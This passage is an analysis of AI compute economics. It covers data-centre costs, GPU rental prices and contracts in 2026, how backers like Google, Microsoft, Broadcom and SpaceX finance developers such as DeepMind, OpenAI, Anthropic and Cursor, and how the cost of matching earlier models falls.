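Electricity makes up most of the running costs. In the model, the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, cooling and power distribution add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. One million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 comes to $0.59 billion a year, or about 7% of the total. Cheap electricity therefore gives a company only a small advantage.

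How long the servers last matters far more. The data centre costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. The purchase price is also uncertain. In its guide to large data centres, Epoch AI puts the initial cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

SemiAnalysis counts about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips per megawatt, or 480,000 in a one-gigawatt data centre. At $8.5 billion a year, each chip-hour costs the owner about $2.02 if every chip is always in use. If the chips are in use half the time, each useful hour costs almost twice as much. The $2.02 is a rough figure because the GB300 is slightly newer than the GB200 in Epoch AI's calculation.

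The estimate for AlphaGo Zero includes only servers and networks. In this model, everything else adds about 47% to their cost. If the same proportion held for AlphaGo Zero, its run would have cost Google $0.42 million instead of $0.29 million.

A hyperscaler that designs its own chips can reduce the $8.5 billion annual cost, though by much less than Nvidia's margin suggests. Servers account for 60% of the total, or $5.1 billion. If chips make up the share of a server's price that Cottier and colleagues assume, they cost $3.1 billion. Paying a quarter of Nvidia's price for equally good chips would save $2.3 billion, or 27% of the total, and paying half would save 18%. The saving could be larger, because Nvidia also earns a margin on other parts of these servers.

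### How the length of a contract changes the price

Customers can rent GPUs by the hour or commit to them for up to five years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue per megawatt that providers receive under different contracts. The last column shows that revenue divided by Epoch AI's estimate of the owner's cost, $8.5 million per megawatt per year.

| Contract | Length | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Multiple of owner's cost |
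|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3–6 months | About $40 million | 4.7 |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million (estimate by the bank HSBC) | 2.6–5.9 |
| Recent contracts of IREN, a cloud provider | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over 2.4 |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | 2.1–2.2 |
| Average for Nscale, another provider | 5 years | $13.5 million | 1.6 |
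| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | 1.1 |

The multiples are approximate, because the contracts cover different chips and may use different measures of power. Newer servers also cost more. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and can earn $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors point out that providers earn that much only on contracts of a few months.

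Shorter contracts cost more largely because the provider takes more risk. After a six-month contract, the provider has to find another customer for hardware that may be out of date. A five-year contract covers most of the servers' useful life, so the customer takes on that risk instead. The longer contract also makes it easier for the provider to borrow. SemiAnalysis reports that providers usually earn a yearly return of 10% to 20% on such projects. Epoch AI's cost figure already includes a normal return for investors, so even a contract at 1.1 times that figure can be profitable.

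A developer that signs a five-year rental contract can pay almost as little as an owner, but it is then committed to the chips, as an owner is.

### Rental prices in 2026

Prices for the same chip differ even more than these contracts do. In July 2026, an H100 cost as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces, but about $11.06 from Google without a commitment, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). In mid-October, the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

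Rents rose for most of the year. SemiAnalysis' price for a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI agents increased, while expensive memory raised the price of new servers and led some providers to delay or cancel data centres. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that increase may come from a change in the mix of chips on offer, because the group includes several models and providers add and remove listings.

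The market weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut its hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned some of the chips it had rented. Even the lower price is more than five times the $2.02 an hour that a GB300 costs its owner.

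### Why owning did not make Grok 4 cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours cost $490 million, or about $1.99 each, using either rental prices or the amortised cost of the chips. Owning the chips therefore cost xAI about as much as renting them would have.

xAI avoided a cloud provider's profit, but it still had to pay Nvidia's. The rental price in the comparison was also low. Before late 2025, providers had many unused GPUs and competed for customers, so they could not charge much more than their costs. The next table applies other H100 prices to the same number of hours.

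| H100 price | Per hour | Cost of 246 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $418 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate for an owner | $1.99 | $490 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $578 million |
| Index of transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $674 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $868 million |
| Google without a commitment, July 2026 | $11.06 | $2.7 billion |

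In October 2025, renting would have been 15% cheaper than owning by this measure. A year later, owning would have been 27% cheaper than renting at the average transaction price. The owner's cost is the same on both dates because the servers were bought earlier, and a company that bought them in 2026 would have paid more. No developer would rent 200,000 GPUs at the price Google charges customers who make no commitment.

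### The income an owner gives up

When a company uses chips that it could have rented out, it gives up the rent, which economists call the opportunity cost. Repeating Grok 4's run in October 2026 would have taken chip-hours worth $674 million at the transaction price, even if xAI recorded a cost of only $490 million.

Large owners of chips can rent them out instead of using them. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although that half also includes the sale of Google's own AI models to businesses. When DeepMind uses a TPU that a cloud customer wants, Google gives up the customer's payment. SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so keeping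 it for SpaceX's own models would have meant giving up less than about $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, since the rent also covers part of Colossus 2.

The opportunity cost of using owned chips is much lower if nobody else wants them. Google did not rent TPUs to outsiders when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, so it lost no rental income, only what its other services could have done with the chips. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the run cost Google little more than electricity, since they would have lost value anyway. The electricity cost about $15,000, for 1.36 million chip-hours at roughly one cent each.

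An owner's spare capacity is cheapest to use when demand is weak, but rental prices are also low then, and the owner bears the cost of any chips it cannot use or rent out. Older chips also lose value. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı's median advertised price for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for the generation that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. A buyer cannot know in advance whether prices for its own chips will rise or fall.

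New owners also face higher financing costs. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. An extra percentage point of interest on $38 billion would cost $380 million in the first year. Developers that rent under long contracts share some of owners' problems. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some appear to have committed to more servers than they can use.

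### When owning saves money and when it secures supply

A company that buys Nvidia GPUs saves money only if it uses them enough. An H100 that costs its owner $1.99 per available hour has to be in use 73% of the time to be cheaper than renting at $2.74 an hour, or 56% of the time at the median advertised price of $3.53. At $1.70, the price of a one-year contract in October 2025, renting is cheaper even if the chip is always in use.

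A single large run rarely justifies buying the chips. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have needed about 1,400 second-generation boards. Even at Google's estimated cost, buying them with servers and networks would have required $58 million, compared with $8.8 million in rent. Owning makes sense if the buyer has other uses for the chips afterwards, such as experiments, later models or answering users' questions.

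Google has the strongest case for owning its chips, since it avoids most of the chip maker's margin and can use its TPUs for many products. Its savings do not depend on unusually high rental prices. A developer that buys Nvidia's chips gains less from owning them, and may gain nothing if it could instead rent on a five-year contract priced close to the provider's cost.

For such a developer, the main benefit of owning chips is that they are available when it needs them. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis struggled to find even 64 H100s to rent. Half of the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity opening before August or September. A long rental contract signed in time offers similar security. Developers typically commit for four or five years when they rent 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs, whereas Grok 4's run used 200,000 for 51 days. Owning the chips did not make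 that run cheaper, but it did make it possible, because xAI could hardly have rented so many for so short a time.

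## How large companies back AI developers

Grok 4's run used 200,000 GPUs, and few developers can buy that many. Most get their compute through a backer, a larger company that gives them compute, money or credit. A backer can own the developer, invest in it while selling it cloud services, guarantee its debts, or start as its supplier and later buy it.

| Form of backing | Case | What the developer gets | What it gives up |
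|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | DeepMind and Google | Chips and salaries, even in years of heavy losses | The final say over its structure and priorities |
| Investor and cloud supplier | OpenAI and Microsoft | Cash and reserved computing | Shares and, for some years, the freedom to use other clouds |
| Guarantor | Anthropic with Broadcom and Google | Larger and cheaper loans for hardware and buildings | The freedom to reduce its payments for years |
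| Supplier turned owner | Cursor and SpaceX | Access to the supplier's data centres | Its independence and one of its main model suppliers |

### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up with hardly any revenue, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind remained a British company, so its yearly accounts are public. They show losses of about £300 million in 2017, the year of AlphaGo Zero, and £477 million in 2019. Loans from the Google group helped cover these losses, and in 2019 a Google subsidiary waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest. An independent company would have had to repay that money or find new investors.

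Chips explain only a small part of the losses. The hardware behind AlphaGo Zero reportedly cost up to $35 million, less than a tenth of DeepMind's loss that year. Staff cost far more, at roughly £470 million in 2019. In 2020, DeepMind reported a profit of £44 million on revenue of £826 million. Its customers were other companies in the Google group, so the profit depended on what the group chose to pay for its research.

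Google also kept the final say over how DeepMind was run. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence, partly because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. One proposal would have given DeepMind a legal structure like a non-profit's, but Google ended the talks. In April 2023, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

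### OpenAI's search for billions a year

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that depended on donations. In early 2017, its leaders concluded that they would need vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post OpenAI published in March 2024 after Musk, one of its founders, sued it. Donors gave the non-profit about $135 million in total, less than $45 million of it from Musk.

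In late 2017, OpenAI's founders decided to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. In February 2018, Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach to Tesla "as its cash cow". He added that only Tesla could hope to rival Google, and that even Tesla would probably fail. The others did not pursue the idea, and Musk left the board that month. In December, he warned them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

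OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit, so they may be one-sided about the quarrel over control. They are better evidence of the need for money, because both sides agreed on it. But the billions were a forecast, and donations could still cover the main run of OpenAI Five, which cost an estimated $11 million to $32 million at list prices.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and left the non-profit in control. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion. In return, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. By May 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft also provided the hardware for GPT-4, which would have cost about $800 million to buy, or six times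 the total OpenAI's donors had given.

OpenAI could bargain for better terms once it had revenue. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October it gave up that right too. Microsoft kept about 27% of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI now also buys computing from Google and Amazon.

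### Investment that returns as cloud revenue

When a cloud provider invests in a developer, the developer often spends part of the money on the provider's computing. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion and the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud. If the provider charges twice its costs, it spends $5 billion supplying the computing and records $10 billion in revenue. It now holds $10 billion worth of shares, but its cash has fallen by only $5 billion.

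The provider gets its shares cheaply only if the chips would otherwise have been idle. If other customers would have rented them at the same price, the provider gives up $10 billion in rent, so the shares cost it the full amount. The revenue is weak evidence of demand because the provider supplied the money. If the developer fails, the provider loses both an investment and a customer.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, began an inquiry into such arrangements in January 2024. A year later, it published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The cloud providers received shares in the developers and certain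 rights to part of their revenue. Some agreements also gave the providers consultation rights, a degree of control, or exclusivity.

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, and for the developers in the partnerships to switch cloud providers. Cloud providers might also learn technical and business secrets that their competitors could not. The staff did not measure these possible effects, and the report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

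Anthropic has been able to add cloud providers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024, and Google was an early investor. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

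Anthropic's commitments have grown much faster than these investments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum that Anthropic owes the three companies at $276.2 billion. Google accounts for $121.3 billion of this, Amazon for $110.0 billion and Microsoft for $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay for this capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only once the provider delivers it. Amazon's investments could reach $33 billion, or 30% of what Anthropic owes it, and Microsoft's could reach 11%. Even if Anthropic spent all of the invested money on these commitments, it would have to find most of the payments elsewhere.

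So far, Anthropic's customers have covered a growing share of its computing costs. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, these costs were about $9 billion, or 55% of the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion. If Anthropic could not have cut these costs, a 45% fall in revenue would have left nothing for salaries or other expenses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

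Anthropic's investors have little formal power over it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company organised by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have to rely on contracts to influence Anthropic, whereas Google bought all of DeepMind and could refuse it independence.

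Outsiders can see only part of these contracts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai's filings mention the deal by name. Amazon and Anthropic also differ by $15.7 billion on the value of the same notes, a form of debt held by Amazon.

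### How Broadcom and Google guarantee Anthropic's debt

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

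The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for TPU systems with a total power of more than one gigawatt:

1. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, borrows the money from investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo.
2. It buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If a sale does not raise enough, Broadcom covers the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

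Broadcom's promise is a backstop, an agreement by a stronger company to cover part of a loss if the borrower or tenant stops paying. Broadcom reportedly limited its exposure to $29 billion, a figure that also appears in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

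The lenders hold three kinds of notes, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's backstop and the order of repayment. A2 would be safer than B even without Broadcom, because its holders are repaid before B's. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion, the holders of A1 and A2 would recover their $30 billion without Broadcom's help, while the holders of B would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for only $20 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the remaining $10 billion owed to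 the holders of A1 and A2, and the holders of B would get nothing.

Part of the gap therefore compensates some lenders for being repaid after the others, so the backstop is worth at most 2.75 points to the holders of A2. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year before any repayment. If lenders would have accepted 7% for a first claim on the racks without Broadcom's backstop, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year.

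Broadcom's backstop may have been worth more to Anthropic than the interest it saved. Investors supplied $4.5 billion, the B tranche, without Broadcom's promise, but nobody knows whether they would have supplied all $34.5 billion on those terms. Epoch AI correctly takes the B tranche as a sign that institutions will lend against Anthropic's own promises, but the tranche is only 13% of the debt.

Broadcom supplies the TPUs, so it is guaranteeing purchases of its own product. It earns money on each deployment without lending the purchase price. However, if Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, used TPUs would also sell for less. Broadcom would then have to cover a larger shortfall while its own sales were falling.

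Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. At each site, a separate project company borrows the money and owns the building. Fluidstack, a cloud provider, rents the building and provides the capacity to Anthropic. The project company uses the rent to repay the debt. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

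The developer TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site accounts for $3.2 billion of this debt. If Fluidstack defaults there, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment that reduces the debt. Google's backstop for each building starts only when that building's lease does, so TeraWulf bears the risk of construction delays and cost overruns. TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire some of its shares. Even with the backstop, lenders charge 7.75% interest. The backstop's effect on that rate is unknown because there is no comparable debt without Google's support.

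Because of these deals, Google is Anthropic's investor, cloud provider and guarantor as well as its competitor. Google earns money from Anthropic's growth even when customers leave Google's own models for Claude.

### Cursor and SpaceX

From the start, Cursor's code editor depended on other companies' models, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which then launched rival coding products, Claude Code and Codex. According to Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue in late 2025, and Cursor made training its own model a priority. Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, so it spent about $120 to provide its service for every $100 it earned.

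Cursor's first in-house models, Composer 1 to Composer 2, improved with each increase in compute. In April 2026, Cursor announced that it wanted to go much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and would train on SpaceX's Colossus machines. In its later announcement of Composer 2.5, quoted in the Reddit post *Completely New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon*, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total compute.

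The partnership gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If SpaceX declined, it would instead pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would exercise the option and pay entirely in its own shares (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

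SpaceX's share price made the purchase easier. By Asplund's figures, the $60 billion equalled about 5% of SpaceX's market value in April but about 2% by the time SpaceX exercised the option. SpaceX also gained records of how programmers edit code and respond to suggestions, which are useful for training a coding model.

Cursor could use SpaceX's machines without being a subsidiary. *The Case for Cursor's Acquisition*, by Contrary Research, lists two joint models released before the purchase took effect, Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Even the $10 billion that SpaceX would have paid for the joint work would have been enough to rent 3.6 billion H100-hours at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour, about 15 times as many as Grok 4 used, if enough chips had been available. For much of 2026, they were not. Ownership gave Cursor longer-term access and a parent that could pay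 for its losses. Cursor expected "access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and lower prices for customers.

Cursor also lost OpenAI as a supplier because of the change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the date for ending Cursor's access to its models and ruled out supplying future ones. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX and was in a long legal dispute with Musk, so it had other reasons to end the contract.

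### Competing with a parent's other customers

A laboratory inside a large company may get only some of that company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of them, or at most about 2 million, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI. The estimates are too uncertain to show which of the two laboratories had more.

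Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates suggest that about half of it was used in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Meta has since moved towards frontier AI and signed large contracts with cloud providers. According to Epoch AI, its AI laboratory probably still had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

SpaceX rents chips in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic under a deal from May 2026, the clearest case of a parent company renting out chips that its own laboratory could have used. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the original price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 at the time, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

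Colossus 1 may have been less useful to SpaceX than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. A tenant could use the site without that connection. The rental therefore does not prove that SpaceX put rent ahead of its own models, but it does show that a rival could get access to a data centre built for Grok.

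The contract has grown since then. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the original terms with those in Anthropic's October filing, under which Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. The monthly price rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but one can end no earlier than early April 2027 and the other no earlier than the end of May.

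A short notice period can hurt either side. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX would also lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Rents fell later in November, a move toward the cheaper compute Musk described.

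SpaceX and Anthropic now both depend on the contract. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other uses for the chips, given the shortage at the time. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts Anthropic's expected payments under longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion of its arrangements can still be cancelled or depend on other companies' financing, buildings or permits, and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. If SpaceX ended the contract in spring, Anthropic would lose a large part of its compute before much of the planned replacement was ready.

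Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI compute than any other company. From 2027 it can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, although Musk has said that Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Even a rich parent company can run short of chips, and then it has to rent more or its AI laboratory has to wait.

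### Whether developers need a backer

Developers can reach the frontier without a parent company. The capacity of OpenAI's rented data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic's was 1.4 gigawatts, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI estimated that xAI, which mostly used its own data centres, had less than half of OpenAI's compute.

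Both OpenAI and Anthropic had backing as they grew, however. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI more than three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic when its revenue was still far below its computing bill. Other investors also put in large sums. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion in a round led by the investment firm ICONIQ. By then, its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. No one can know whether such investors would have paid for the earlier models if the cloud companies had not.

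Anthropic's debt better illustrates when a guarantor matters. At 8.5%, the rate for the unbacked tranche, interest on $34.5 billion would be $2.9 billion a year. That was about a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and the company would also have had to repay the debt and pay its other computing bills. By May 2026, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same interest would have been about 6% of it.

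By October, Anthropic could have paid for the TPU systems in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised from investors, of which $131 billion was still available. On these figures, Broadcom's backstop let Anthropic buy the systems some months earlier than it could have alone. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic now also plans to set up its own data centres.

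More compute lets a developer serve more customers and train better models, which raises revenue and makes lenders willing to finance the next purchase. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, as long as suppliers keep covering part of the risk. Its main example is a company whose annualised revenue rose fivefold in five months. A developer with slower revenue growth would need a guarantor for longer and have more trouble finding one.

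## The cost of being first and the cost of catching up

The cost of training a frontier model is growing about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability is falling, because chips improve and developers find better methods and data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A company can therefore match last year's best model for much less than it would cost to build the best new one.

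### Cheaper Go programs

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks. It reached a superhuman level and beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Leela Zero, a volunteer project, ran for several years on GPU time that its supporters donated. Its last networks were stronger than ELF OpenGo's but also twice as deep.

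David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed KataGo, which needed far less hardware. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 V100s. It won 60% to 64% of its games against ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches.

The table compares these runs with AlphaGo Zero's, using the 2018 rental price of $2.48 per V100-hour for the GPUs.

| Program | Hardware and time | Estimated rental cost |
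|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Google's TPUs | $5–10 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Google's TPUs | $750,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s for 13–14 days | $1.6 million |
| KataGo, first run | Up to 28 V100s for 19 days | $31,000 |
| KataGo, later networks | Over 15,000 V100-days | Over $890,000 |

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run cost 160 to 330 times as much as KataGo's first run, but nobody has played the two programs against each other, and AlphaGo Zero's network had twice as many layers. The comparison with ELF OpenGo is more reliable because the two networks were about the same size and the programs have played each other. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's GPU time. Wu got the same factor by counting how often each program evaluated a position and adjusting for network size. Against Leela Zero, he estimates a saving of about tenfold, but this figure is rougher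 because some of Leela Zero's data is no longer online and software faults slowed the first part of its training.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one change removed at a time.

| Change | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting territory and score | The network also forecasts who will hold each point of the board and by how much the winner will lead | 1.65 times as long |
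| Summaries of the whole board | Some layers combine information from all points, not only neighbouring ones | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs | The network receives facts such as which stones a player can capture by force | 1.55 times |
| Mixed search lengths | A quarter of the moves get a long search and the rest a short one | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the reply | The network also forecasts the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
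| Forced exploration | The search has to try some unlikely moves, but the network does not learn to imitate the bad ones | 1.25 times |

Several of these changes let the network learn more from each game. AlphaZero's network learned to forecast the winner from a single result per game, and a loss didn't show which part of the board it had misjudged. KataGo's forecasts of territory provide that information. KataGo also mixes long and short searches. Long searches produce better moves for the network to imitate, but they require more computation per game, and the network needs many games to learn to forecast the winner. For most of its run, KataGo used up to 1,000 simulations for a long search and 200 for a short one, or about 400 per move on average. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 for every move.

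Multiplied together, the six factors give about a 9-fold saving, well short of 50-fold. Wu believes this understates their effect, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to how the systems ran on their hardware. KataGo also began with a small network, which needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per position as the full-sized one, and switched to the full-sized network only after 7.5 days.

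*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later, stronger networks at over 15,000 V100-days, 29 times as much as its first run. Better methods had greatly reduced the compute needed to match ELF OpenGo, but training networks stronger than that still took a lot.

### Falling costs in language models

For language models, the best-documented fall in cost is in running them, not training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a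 year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles.

The price of a model's answers can fall even if training has not become cheaper. A developer can spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Prices also depend on the company's profit margin, and a company may sell below cost to win customers.

Estimates for training are much less certain, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions it found ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. However, the paper describes this method as "quite unreliable".

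*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives one of the highest estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far, and the slope gives the yearly fall. The weighted average of the slopes is 60-fold and the median is 16-fold. The results for single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines pass through only two models. A reader of the post objected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold,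 so the median is the safer figure.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that compute efficiency in training improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. In one of its comparisons, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Most estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training.

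Chips also deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together with a tenfold gain in training efficiency, this would make a given level of ability about 15 times cheaper to reach after a year. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train, so matching it a year later would cost $33 million. At the two ends of Epoch AI's range for the efficiency gain, it would cost $7 million or $164 million. Companies that rented GPUs in 2026 saved less than this because rental prices rose for most of the year.

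### How followers save

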